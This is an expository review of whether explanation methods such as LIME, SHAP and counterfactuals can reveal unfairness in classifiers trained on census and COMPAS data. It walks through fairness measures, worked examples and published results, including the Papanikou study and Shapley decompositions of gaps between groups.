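# Can explanations be trusted to reveal unfairness in AI models? Agreement between explanation methods and the choices that change the answer

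## Fairness measures, explanation methods and the steps that connect them

Explanation methods are procedures for finding out why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. Some score each input feature by how far it pushed the prediction up or down; others look for a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Developers use them to debug models, and auditors use them to look for unfair treatment of groups. Researchers disagree about how much such an audit can establish. Some hold that explanations can detect bias, some would explain the difference between the groups directly, and others consider feature importance poor evidence about fairness.

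In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) carried out an audit of this kind. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which people in a US census sample earn more than $50,000 a year. The model was right 82% of the time, but the share of men it predicted to be high earners was 16.5 percentage points higher than the share of women. A lender that approved loans on this prediction would approve a smaller share of women than men. An auditor will want to know which features are responsible for the gap, such as hours worked, occupation, marital status or recorded sex.

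### The Adult and ACS census data

The sample is the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people by 14 attributes. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, in 1996 (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced it to the 1994 Current Population Survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it (*Retiring Adult*, 2021).

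Ding and colleagues also argued for replacing the dataset. Its categories are dated, its documentation is thin, and its $50,000 income threshold is awkwardly high. In 1994, that was the 76th percentile of incomes overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Because so few women are above the threshold, a standard logistic regression reaches 92.7% accuracy on women against 85% overall, whereas models often do worse on disadvantaged groups. The size of the measured unfairness changed when Ding and colleagues moved the threshold.

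Their substitutes come from the American Community Survey (ACS), which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The closest replacement, ACSIncome, keeps the $50,000 income threshold and has 1,664,500 records for 2018. It includes only people over 16 who usually worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100. Researchers can draw samples by state and year. In 2023 records, Papanikou and colleagues found that the gap between men and women was 10.8 points in California and 25.6 in Louisiana.

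### Measures of unfair outcomes

Suppose a model scores 100 men and 100 women. Forty of the men earn over $50,000, and the model selects 30 of them, plus 6 of the 60 who earn less. Twenty of the women earn over $50,000, and the model selects 12 of them, plus 4 of the 80 who earn less. Here ŷ = 1 means that the model selects a person, and y = 1 means that the person earns over $50,000.

The selection-rate gap compares the shares of each group that the model selects:

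P(ŷ = 1 | man) − P(ŷ = 1 | woman) = 36/100 − 16/100 = 0.20

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this. A firm could meet the requirement by selecting qualified men and unqualified women at equal rates. A model that made no mistakes could also fail it. In the example, such a model would select 40 men and 20 women, and the gap would still be 0.20.

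They proposed two criteria that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires that people who really have the favourable outcome stand the same chance of selection in both groups:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, man) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, woman)

The rates are 30/40 = 0.75 for men and 12/20 = 0.60 for women, so the model misses the condition by a difference of 0.15. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with y = 0. Those rates are 6/60 = 0.10 for men and 4/80 = 0.05 for women, so among people who do not earn over $50,000, men are twice as likely as women to benefit from a mistake.

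*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) lists another criterion, sufficiency, which requires a selection or a rejection to be equally reliable for both groups. It also cites the known result that a model cannot in general satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency together. An auditor therefore has to choose a criterion before looking for causes, and this choice is ethical.

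All of these measures need a whole group of people. Individual unfairness has a value for a single input. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used it for hate-speech classifiers, where researchers can rewrite a comment so that it mentions a different group:

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups |

Here f is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for the original text x, and each x′ is the same text with another group's name. If a model gives a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and the same comment 0.60 when it names Christians and 0.70 when it names Jews, the individual unfairness is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.

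The swap measures only how much the model depends on the words that change. An income model with no sex column would have nothing to swap, so it would score zero on the equivalent test, but it could still select far fewer women. When Papanikou and colleagues retrained their Adult model without the sex column, the selection-rate gap fell only from 0.165 to 0.152.

### Fair outcomes, fair process and two kinds of discrimination

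The gap survives because other columns carry much of the same information. In Adult, marital status is a proxy for sex, and so is the "relationship" column, which has values such as husband and wife. Hardt and colleagues call such columns redundant encodings and cite them as the reason ignoring the protected attribute does not work.

Lawyers and fairness researchers distinguish direct discrimination, where a decision depends on membership of the protected group, from indirect discrimination, where a rule never uses membership but still disadvantages the group. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Removing the sex column stops a model from using sex directly but may barely reduce indirect discrimination.

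An auditor cannot tell from a selection-rate gap which kind is present. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds depend only on the predictions, the true outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues proved that no such measure can distinguish between certain cases that differ in how the features relate to one another, even when people might judge one case fair and another unfair.

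Process fairness concerns which features a model uses and whether their use is acceptable. Papanikou and colleagues adopt four considerations from earlier work by Nina Grgić-Hlača and co-authors. A feature is easier to defend if it reflects a voluntary choice, if people can measure it reliably, if using it does not invade privacy, and if it has a causal link to the outcome. Explanation methods can at best show which features the model relies on. Whether marital status may count in a loan decision remains a legal and moral question. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that even proof that a protected attribute influenced a decision does not settle the legal case, because the law sometimes allows a justification.

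### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple one. The software generates artificial variants of the case, gets the model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model g, usually linear, by minimizing

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

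where f(z) is the original model's prediction for variant z, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

On tabular data, the default version of LIME adds a step that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed in detail in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. It first cuts each continuous feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. For every artificial person, it picks a bin at random and then a value inside it. The linear model's only information about each of these features is whether the artificial person is in the same bin as the real one. If the real applicant is 44 and her bin runs from 37 to 48, the coefficient for age estimates how much the predicted probability changes when someone is in that range instead of another. The linear model therefore treats ages 38 and 47 the same, but a birthday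 that moves someone into the next bin can change the explanation completely.

### How Shapley values work

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to explain predictions and released the SHAP software. The features are the players. One adds them to the prediction one at a time, records how much each changes it, and averages over every possible order. As a formula, the value of feature i is

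φᵢ = Σ w(S) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), with w(S) = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The number of features in S is s, and the total number of features is n. The weight w(S) is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are present.

Suppose a model with two features, sex and marital status, gives a married woman a probability of 0.40, and its average prediction is 0.24. With only her sex present, the prediction is 0.12, and with only her marital status, it is 0.44. If sex comes first, it contributes −0.12 and marital status +0.28. If marital status comes first, it contributes +0.20 and sex −0.04. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, −0.08 for sex and +0.24 for marital status. They add up to 0.16, the difference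 between her prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property along with two other natural ones.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software substitutes values from reference data, a sample of other people's records, and averages the results. An alternative uses only values that are plausible given the features present, and the two methods agree only when the features are independent. The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. A 12-feature model of incomes in the Adult dataset has 4,096 sets, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 1,500 samples and 40 reference records. This sampling version, KernelSHAP, obtains Shapley values from a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression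 returns Shapley values only under a particular weighting, which LIME does not use.

### How counterfactual explanations work

A counterfactual explanation has the form "you would have been approved if your income had been $10,000 higher". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* set out a standard way of computing one. A search starts from a person x and looks for a nearby x′ that minimizes

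λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired prediction, d measures how far x′ has moved, and the search raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. The distance adds up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's typical spread, so that a dollar of income does not weigh as much as a year of age.

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) extended the idea with DiCE, software that can return several different counterfactuals at once. In its basic scheme, any change to a categorical feature counts as a distance of 1, so a change of sex counts as much as a change of occupation. Counterfactuals that alter race or sex are useless as advice, but Mothilal and colleagues noted that they can expose bias.

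A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the model depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. The 2017 paper tested a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The counterfactuals changed race for Black students but not for white students, so someone who looked only at the white students' explanations would have seen no sign that the network depended on race.

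### Why the numbers are not comparable

Suppose each extra weekly hour of work adds 0.01 to the predicted probability, and people work 40 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 12 hours. With binning switched off, LIME reports the slope per standard deviation, which is 0.12 for everyone. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features gives a Shapley value of 0.01 × (hours − 40), which is +0.10 for someone who works 50 hours and zero for someone who works 40. Both methods describe the model correctly, but LIME reports a slope while the Shapley value measures the effect of a person's difference from the average, so 0.12 from LIME and a Shapley value of zero don't show that LIME found a stronger effect.

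*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce (2026)* converts the local linear model's output into a deviation from a reference before comparing it with a Shapley value. Patel divides each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions for that case and compares only the resulting shares. Units can vary even within one method. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method (2026)* applies SHAP to two models with different output scales, so it compares only the rankings within each model. Papanikou and colleagues kept LIME's default binning on Adult, while Patel turned it off, so their coefficients for age measure different things. A counterfactual gives a list of changes and a total distance, but no contribution per feature.

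### The steps from data to verdict

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these techniques in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, such as the choice of reference and the meaning of "absent". A fairness audit involves further choices before and after the explanation. The steps of the pipeline are listed below in order.

1. **Encode the data.** Someone decides whether age enters as a number or in ranges, and how many categories race has. Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, note that analysts often merge small racial categories into "other". If race occupies several yes-or-no columns, the auditor has to add up their attributions to get the total for race.

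2. **Train the model.** Papanikou and colleagues used a random forest and repeated the work with XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

3. **Choose the explanation method and the reference data.** This fixes what the numbers mean and whom each person is compared with.

4. **Choose whose predictions to explain.** Papanikou and colleagues match the people to the fairness measure. For demographic parity they apply LIME and SHAP to everyone the model selected; for equal opportunity, to those it selected correctly; for equalized odds, to correct and mistaken selections separately. Counterfactuals go to rejected people instead, since they are the ones who need a different result. The attributions for demographic parity thus leave out the rejected women, whose number is what makes the gap.

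5. **Aggregate.** The auditor averages the individual explanations within each group, with or without their signs. If sex adds 0.07 for every man and subtracts 0.07 for every woman, the average size is 0.07 in both groups and the difference disappears. Signed averages preserve it. For counterfactuals, the auditor can count how often each feature changes, or average the distance people would have to move.

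6. **Compare the groups.** For attributions the usual quantity is the attribution gap, the difference between two groups in a feature's average attribution. In the example just given it is 0.14 for sex.

7. **Reach a verdict.** The auditor decides how large a gap has to be before it counts, and whether the features behind it are ones the model may use. A second explanation method may give other features, another order or opposite signs, and the auditor then has to decide what to make of the disagreement.

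## The view that explanations can detect bias

Two lenders can have the same gap in selection rates between men and women even if one model lowers women's scores directly and the other raises scores for long working hours. These cases need different remedies. Researchers who use explanations in audits try to tell them apart by looking for the features that lower one group's predictions, checking whether the protected attribute is among them, and searching for proxies when the model has no access to that attribute.

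Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, give a legal reason for using explanations to detect bias. Under EU law, a rule that disadvantages a protected group can still be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate. To apply that test, a judge needs to know which feature produced the gap between groups, not just that a gap exists. They would leave the audit to independent third parties, because explanation methods often disagree and a company that audits itself could pick whichever explanation hides the problem.

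Explanations might also expose problems that outcome measures miss. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that a model's outputs can meet every standard fairness criterion even if the model reaches them unfairly. For example, a lender could approve equal shares of men and women while its model judged men by income and women by marital status.

*From Explaining to Diagnosing* (2025) agrees that explanations can help identify bias, but says researchers rarely ask whether the bias began in the system or in society. If an explanation points to marital status, the model may have exaggerated a pattern in the data or reproduced a real difference in earnings. Developers can correct the exaggeration, but reducing the difference in earnings requires social change.

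### Earlier methods: SHAP on COMPAS, and PreCoF

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) restates the usual fairness criteria in terms of Shapley values. In its version, a model satisfies demographic parity if the protected attribute's average absolute Shapley value is close to zero. It satisfies equal opportunity if, among people who actually have the favourable outcome, that attribute's Shapley values are distributed alike in both groups.

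They tried this on COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They had no access to the original model, so they trained an XGBoost model to imitate its scores. As a control, they shuffled the race column so that it carried no information. The average absolute Shapley value of race was 0.05 with the real column and 0.01 with the shuffled one. Being white pushed people towards a low-risk score and being Black pushed them away from it.

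The shuffled column is useful because it shows how large an attribution race gets when its values are random. But the test has two weaknesses. First, an imitation can use race directly even where the original model relied on other features correlated with race. Second, the new definition of demographic parity measures direct use of the protected attribute, whereas the original definition measures outcomes, so a model with no race column would pass however unequal its decisions were. Even with the column present, a model can make little direct use of race and still produce very unequal outcomes. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a neural network trained on Adult in which race has a SHAP importance of only 0.010, although one racial group's selection rate is 56% of the other's.

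Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, designed a counterfactual method for models that lack the protected attribute. They train the model without it and then examine everyone the model rejects. For each feature in turn, they substitute a range of common values and check whether any of them reverses the decision. A feature's score is

PreCoF(j) = share of rejected women whom a change in j alone would save − the same share of rejected men

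In a toy example with ten pupils, a model fails everyone from School 2 and everyone with a low IQ. It fails four of the five girls and three of the five boys. Changing school would let all four of those girls pass but only one of the three boys, so school scores the difference between the two proportions, 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Hobby scores zero because the model doesn't use it, even though it is more closely correlated with gender than school is.

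On the Adult dataset, with sex still in the model, changing the recorded sex to male would have turned 13 people in the test set into predicted high earners, while changing it to female would have done so for one. After Goethals and colleagues removed sex, marital status was the most overrepresented feature in women's explanations. Removing it as well barely changed the selection-rate gap, which was 0.170 with both columns, 0.171 without sex and 0.168 without either. The remaining "relationship" column still carried information about sex, because only men have the value "husband".

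The same procedure worked much better on data about juvenile offenders in Catalonia. After foreign status was removed, the top feature was national group, an obvious proxy for it. Removing national group as well cut the gap between locals and foreigners from 0.119 to 0.010 and lowered accuracy by less than two points. So an explanation can correctly identify a feature behind the gap, but whether deleting that feature closes the gap depends on what the remaining columns contain.

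Goethals and colleagues also compared PreCoF with a version that uses SHAP. On their five datasets, the two versions mostly agreed on the top features but often differed on the less important ones. They then randomly assigned genders to the customers in a bank dataset and added a proxy for gender. The SHAP version ranked the proxy first, but PreCoF missed it because the proxy changed people's scores without moving anyone across the decision threshold of 0.5. When they raised the threshold to 0.7 or 0.8, PreCoF also ranked the proxy first. Both results were correct, since Shapley values explain scores and counterfactuals explain decisions, but an auditor using only PreCoF at the 0.5 threshold would have missed the proxy.

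### LIME, SHAP and DiCE on three census datasets

The study by Papanikou and colleagues is the fullest test of this view because it applied three kinds of explanation to the same models. They trained a random forest on each of three datasets, Adult, the 2023 California census records and the 2023 Louisiana records. For each demographic group, they explained the predictions for 100 people in each outcome category, such as correct selections or mistaken rejections. They used 50 people for Louisiana, where they had less data. They ran LIME with its default settings and SHAP in its exact form. DiCE produced one counterfactual per person and could change any feature, including sex and race.

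The table gives the main results for sex. The LIME and SHAP rows show attribution gaps for the sex column among people the model selected. The DiCE row shows how much more often counterfactuals changed the sex value for women than for men, among people the model rejected. The last two rows are for models retrained without the sex column.

| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap, men minus women | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
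| LIME attribution gap | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| SHAP attribution gap | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| DiCE difference, percentage points | 43 | 10 | 16 |
| Selection-rate gap without the sex column | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |
| Fall in the gap | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.127 |

All three models selected men more often than women, and selected White people more often than Black people by 0.099 on Adult, 0.137 in California and 0.261 in Louisiana. The gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds were in the same direction. Papanikou and colleagues call all of these differences significant, but one, the equal-opportunity gap of 0.112 by race on Adult, has a z-score of 1.84, just below the conventional minimum of 1.96.

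In LIME's explanations, the sex column raised men's predictions and lowered women's in all three datasets. SHAP showed the same pattern most clearly in California and Louisiana. Marital status, relationship, age and race also had large attributions. The researchers regard these features as not directly related to the task, and most of them also favoured men and White people. In California, unlike in the other two datasets, both methods ranked weekly working hours first.

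This pattern was visible only when the attributions kept their signs. When Papanikou and colleagues averaged the absolute values of LIME's attributions on the Adult dataset, sex seemed to matter almost equally for men and women, and the averages no longer showed that it counted against women.

DiCE changed more features for women and Black people than for men and White people. It changed race more often for Black people than for White people, by 66 percentage points on Adult, 52 in California and 62 in Louisiana. But some frequent changes reveal little about fairness. On Adult, nearly every counterfactual changed relationship and marital status, for men as well as women. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that methods like DiCE were built to help individuals obtain a different outcome, not to audit fairness.

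The best evidence that the attributions follow the direction of bias comes from an extra experiment on COMPAS. The model in that experiment gave men the favourable prediction 22 percentage points less often than women, whereas the income models favoured men. The attributions also reversed, with being male lowering a person's score. A method that attributed lower scores to being female in every dataset could not have produced this result.

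### The distances to a counterfactual

Papanikou and colleagues also measured how far each rejected person was from their counterfactual. They report that the distance was consistently greater for women and Black people, but that claim is too strong. On the Adult dataset, the average distance was 5.11 for women and 3.91 for men. Among Louisianans whom the model wrongly rejected, however, the distance was greater for men (3.62) than for women (3.20).

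Two other averages look like errors: 22.98 for Black Californians whom the model wrongly rejected, and 20.64 for Louisiana men whom it correctly rejected. Every other figure is between 2 and 6. The 20.64 average also contradicts the claim about women, whose average was 5.42.

The overall average supports the suspicion. The average for everyone the model rejected should lie between the averages for the wrongly rejected and the correctly rejected. For Black Californians, those two averages are 22.98 and 4.16, but the overall average is 4.01. The numbers fit if 22.98 is a misprint for 2.98. A single extreme counterfactual in a separate sample could also explain the mismatch, so neither of the odd figures can support a conclusion.

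The check also indicates how much the ordinary figures vary by chance. On Adult, the average for all rejected Black people is 5.62, although the two subgroups average only 3.08 and 5.04. The most likely reason is that the researchers drew a different sample for each category. The overall average is 0.58 above the higher subgroup average, which is more than some of the differences between groups, such as the 0.20 between rejected men and women in Louisiana.

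### Removing the protected attribute

Papanikou and colleagues retrained each model without sex as an input, then explained the new models to find out which other features account for the gap. They separately retrained and explained the models without race.

Removing the sex column shrank the selection-rate gap by only 8% on Adult, but by 41% in California and 50% in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by less than three points. The researchers conclude that violations persist. That is clearly true for selection rates, but the remaining equal-opportunity gaps by sex were 0.063, 0.001 and 0.043, none of them statistically significant. Removing race from the Adult model slightly widened the gap by race, from 0.099 to 0.102.

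When sex was removed from the Adult dataset, the attributions of marital status and relationship rose considerably under both LIME and SHAP, and the increase mostly benefited men. These two columns and occupation are the most strongly associated with sex. The versions of the California and Louisiana census records that the researchers used have no relationship column, and in them sex is associated mainly with occupation. That may be why removing sex made more difference in those two states.

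The increase in other features' Shapley values after retraining without sex is weak evidence of discrimination on its own. A person's Shapley values must add up to the difference between their prediction and the average prediction. If retraining leaves both predictions roughly unchanged, other features must make up what sex used to contribute. An auditor learns more from seeing which features make up the difference. If they are "husband" and "wife", the model has found a substitute for sex, whereas a shift to working hours would be easier to defend.

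### What the perturbation curves show

Papanikou and colleagues also conclude that the explanation methods are consistent with one another, and that users can trust them to some extent. They rely here on perturbation curves, which test whether the features that an explanation ranks highest really matter to the model. The test replaces the top-ranked feature with its average value, then the second as well, and so on, and records how far the prediction drops. The score, known as AOPC, is

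AOPC(K) = average over people of (1/K) × Σ ( f(x) − f(x with its top k features replaced) )

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K. A good ranking produces large drops early. The researchers ran the test on 500 people from Adult and included a random ranking for comparison. LIME, SHAP and DiCE all beat the random ranking, and the curves for LIME and SHAP were steeper than the one for DiCE.

A feature ranking that beats a random one contains information about what drives the model's predictions, but two such rankings can score about equally well without resembling each other. Suppose the model gives a man a probability of 0.80. One method ranks marital status and education highest, and replacing them lowers the prediction first to 0.55 and then to 0.40. The score is the average drop from the original prediction, so drops of 0.25 and 0.40 give 0.325. Another method ranks relationship and occupation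 highest, with predictions of 0.57 and 0.41 and a score of 0.31. Both rankings would easily beat a random one, yet they share neither of their top two features. Establishing whether the methods agree requires comparing their rankings directly.

The curves are of little use for judging fairness either, because they average over everyone. A feature that raises men's and women's predictions equally can rank first yet explain none of the gap between them. The replacement step also creates people unlike any in the data, as Papanikou and colleagues acknowledge. Marital status, for instance, has no meaningful average, so the test may be measuring how the model responds to impossible inputs.

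### Whether larger attributions go with larger gaps

If explanations can detect bias, a model with a larger selection-rate gap should also have larger differences in its explanations. The gap by sex is largest in Louisiana, then on Adult, then in California. LIME's attribution gaps have the same order. SHAP's order is Louisiana, California, Adult, and DiCE's is Adult, Louisiana, California. An auditor using SHAP would conclude that sex hardly matters in the Adult model, while one using DiCE would consider that model the worst of the three.

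LIME's success in ordering the three datasets is weak evidence, because a random order would match one time in six. LIME also does poorly at comparing sex and race within a dataset. In the California data, the selection-rate gap is wider by race (0.137) than by sex (0.108), but LIME's attribution gap is smaller for race (0.030) than for sex (0.116).

For race on Adult, the methods give conflicting results. LIME's attribution gap is 0.002, which is close to zero. SHAP's is −0.092, which should mean that the race column favoured Black people among those the model selected. The paper describes the subtraction the other way round, but its positive figures for sex go with attributions that favour men. DiCE changed race 66 percentage points more often for Black people than for White people. The selection-rate gap was 9.9 points in favour of White people.

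The mismatch does not prove that SHAP described the models wrongly. The attribution for sex concerns the model's use of the sex column, while the selection-rate gap also includes the effect of proxies. A fairer comparison is with the last row of the table, which shows how much the gap fell when the researchers removed that column. It fell by 0.127 in Louisiana, 0.044 in California and 0.013 on Adult, which matches SHAP's order and not LIME's. This comparison also covers only three datasets, and a retrained model can rely more on proxies than the old one did. Still, SHAP may have been right that the Adult model made little use of recorded sex, because marital status and relationship already contained most of the information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives some independent support for preferring SHAP, since it built a fairness test on explanations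 and found the test more stable with SHAP than with LIME on synthetic data.

The study is also too small to settle the matter. Papanikou and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the attribution gaps, but one can estimate them for DiCE. If about half of the counterfactuals in each group change sex, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points with 100 people per group and 20 points with 50. Adult's 43-point difference is well above both margins, but California's 10 and Louisiana's 16 can't be told apart. Louisiana's difference was 16 points among all rejected people but only 2 among the wrongly rejected and 2 among the correctly rejected, which also suggests a lot of noise.

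All the figures above come from a single random forest per dataset. Papanikou and colleagues report similar patterns for XGBoost, but it also combines decision trees. More seriously, every model they tested was unfair by at least one outcome measure, so the study cannot show how often explanations would make a fair model look unfair. Jain and colleagues came closer to testing this with a shuffled race column, but they did so for only one model.

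### A larger test with neural networks

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, looked for the relationship across 140 neural networks, trained with seven methods on five splits of each of four datasets. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves from a reference case to the real one in small steps and adds up each feature's effect on the prediction. They explained the prediction for each person twice, once with each group's average member as the reference, where the average covered only people with the same true outcome. The more the two explanations differed, the larger the model's explanation disparity.

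Explanation disparity had only a weak correlation with the equalized-odds gap (0.244), so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.383 on a German credit dataset and practically zero (−0.018) on Adult. On COMPAS, two training methods produced the same average equalized-odds gap (0.023) but different explanation disparities (0.193 and 0.034).

Part of this weakness comes from the study's design. Twenty of the 140 networks came from a method that Popoola and Sheppard had built to reduce explanation disparity, which weakens the link between that disparity and outcomes. On COMPAS, most training methods had an average gap of 0.023, so there was little variation for anything to correlate with. Popoola and Sheppard also measured how much a person's explanation depends on the choice of reference group, which is different from an attribution gap for sex or race.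 Their result therefore doesn't refute Papanikou and colleagues, who asked whether the protected attribute pushes the groups in opposite directions.

Researchers have also tested whether changing a model's explanations changes its outcomes. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that training a model for fairness in its attributions also made its outcomes fairer. But Popoola and Sheppard found little improvement in outcomes on the Adult dataset, even though their method penalized both explanation disparity and unequal outcomes. It reduced explanation disparity by 72%, from 0.191 to 0.054, while the equalized-odds gap barely changed, from 0.142 to 0.141.

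## The view that the gap between groups should be explained directly

The audits described so far explain individual predictions and then check whether one feature's attribution gap resembles the gap in outcomes. Some researchers prefer to start from the gap between the groups and divide all of it among the features. If the gap is in average scores, this needs no new explanation method, because the Shapley attribution gaps of all the features add up to exactly that gap.

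### The score-gap identity

Because Shapley values are additive, a model f with n features gives a person the score

f(x) = b + φ₁(x) + … + φₙ(x)

where b is the average score in the reference data, or baseline. The average score of men is therefore b plus the average Shapley value of each feature among men, and the same holds for women. Subtracting one from the other removes b:

average score of men − average score of women = Σ ( average φᵢ among men − average φᵢ among women )

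Each term in the sum is an attribution gap. Suppose the baseline is 0.24. Among men, sex adds 0.03 on average, marital status 0.05 and working hours 0.02. Among women, each feature subtracts as much as it adds among men. The average prediction is then 0.34 for men and 0.14 for women. Of the 0.20 gap, 0.06 comes from sex, 0.10 from marital status and 0.04 from working hours.

The derivation requires attributions that add up to the score and a baseline that is the same for both groups. LIME's coefficients need not add up to the score, so the identity does not hold for them. It also fails for averages of absolute Shapley values, because positive and negative contributions no longer offset each other.

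A more common problem is that attribution gaps computed on scores add up to the gap in average scores, which can differ from the gap in selection rates. Suppose two men score 0.9 and 0.3 and two women score 0.6 each. The average scores are equal, so the attribution gaps add up to zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model selects one of the men and both women, a gap of 50 percentage points. An auditor can avoid this problem by explaining the decision itself, coded as 0 or 1, since the identity holds for any output.

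Attribution gaps also depend on which people are included. For demographic parity, Papanikou and colleagues used only the people the model selected. Within that group, Shapley attribution gaps add up to the difference in average score between selected men and selected women, which can be tiny even when the model selects far more men. This may be one reason why SHAP's gaps did not follow the selection-rate gaps in their study.

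### A Shapley game on the measure itself

Equal opportunity fits the identity if the auditor explains 0-or-1 decisions and includes only people whose true outcome is favourable. Sufficiency doesn't fit, because it compares the true outcomes of selected people, and Shapley values of predictions don't add up to true outcomes.

A more general solution uses the fairness measure as the payoff of the game. The payoff v(S) is then the value of the measure when the model has only the features in S, and the usual Shapley formula divides the total among the features. Suppose the gap in an error rate is zero with no features, 0.12 with marital status alone, 0.06 with hours alone and 0.20 with both. Marital status adds 0.12 if it comes first and 0.14 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.13. Hours adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its share is 0.07. The shares add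 up to the full gap of 0.20. The same procedure works for any measure that the auditor can compute for every set of features.

The auditor still has to decide how to remove a feature. They can keep the trained model and fill in values from reference data, which shows what that model does, or train a new model without the feature, which shows what a model could learn from the remaining columns. Retraining can assign part of the gap to a column that the original model ignores. When values are filled in to explain a gap in error rates, the calculation assumes that a person's true outcome stays the same when the software changes their features, which *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) notes may not be realistic.

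### From Lundberg to FairCanary

Lundberg applied Shapley values to demographic parity in 2020. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, demonstrates the decomposition on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Men and women in the simulation are equally likely to default, so any gap in predicted risk comes from an error the programmer introduced. In one version, the data understate women's incomes by random amounts of up to $30,000. The model then predicts higher risk for women, and the decomposition correctly traces the gap to reported income.

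Errors in the training outcomes are harder to trace. When the data omit some of women's defaults, no gap appears at first, because none of the four features reveals an applicant's sex. The programmer then adds a score for purchases from "brand X", which is correlated with sex. The model uses this score to reproduce the error, and the decomposition attributes the gap to the purchases, although the fault lies in the recorded defaults. According to the tutorial, the income result would look the same if women really earned less, so an auditor needs other evidence to judge whether the income column is wrong.

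*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) defines a game whose Shapley values add up to the gap between groups. The method multiplies each person's score by +1 or −1 according to group, divides it by the group's share of the population, and averages the resulting Shapley values. Multiplying a score by a constant multiplies its Shapley values by the same constant, so for demographic parity the result is again the attribution gap. The construction also covers equalized odds and conditional demographic parity, which allows group differences explained by certain accepted features.

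They also calculated how much each feature contributes to accuracy. On the Adult dataset, marital status contributed the most, but it also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. A developer can use the two figures to weigh the likely loss of accuracy from removing the column against the likely reduction in the gap.

Begley and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty on the influence of sex. The new model did not depend on recorded sex, so the contribution of sex to the gap dropped to zero, while those of marital status and relationship rose. But the new model made the same prediction as the old one in more than 98% of test cases, and the gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The researchers argue that developers cannot hide unfairness from this method, since the contributions must still add up to the gap. But an auditor can measure the gap without any explanation, and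 a developer can still change how it is divided among the features.

Ghosh and colleagues used the identity to monitor models after deployment. Monitoring systems often store an explanation for every prediction, so their system, FairCanary, averages the stored attributions by group. It can also compare people at the same rank, such as the top tenth of men with the top tenth of women. In a simulation with 20,000 job seekers a day, a bug on the second day recorded all women with postgraduate education as having the lower level. The gap in predicted salary went from $156 in women's favour to $8,677 against them, and the decomposition assigned most of it to education. The size of the change is odd, since a fifth of the job seekers were postgraduates and the bug cost each woman among them $20,000, which implies an average loss of about $4,000 across all women.

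The same simulation shows how much the gap between groups can differ between scores and decisions. On the day of the bug, the shares of men and women with predicted salaries above $100,000 differed by 8.3 percentage points. At $200,000, the difference was only one point. Neither would have triggered an alarm at the 20-point threshold the researchers chose.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) decomposes the distance between the groups' whole score distributions and separates positive from negative bias. For auditors who cannot run the model on altered inputs, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) measures how much information about the protected attribute a feature and the final decision share.

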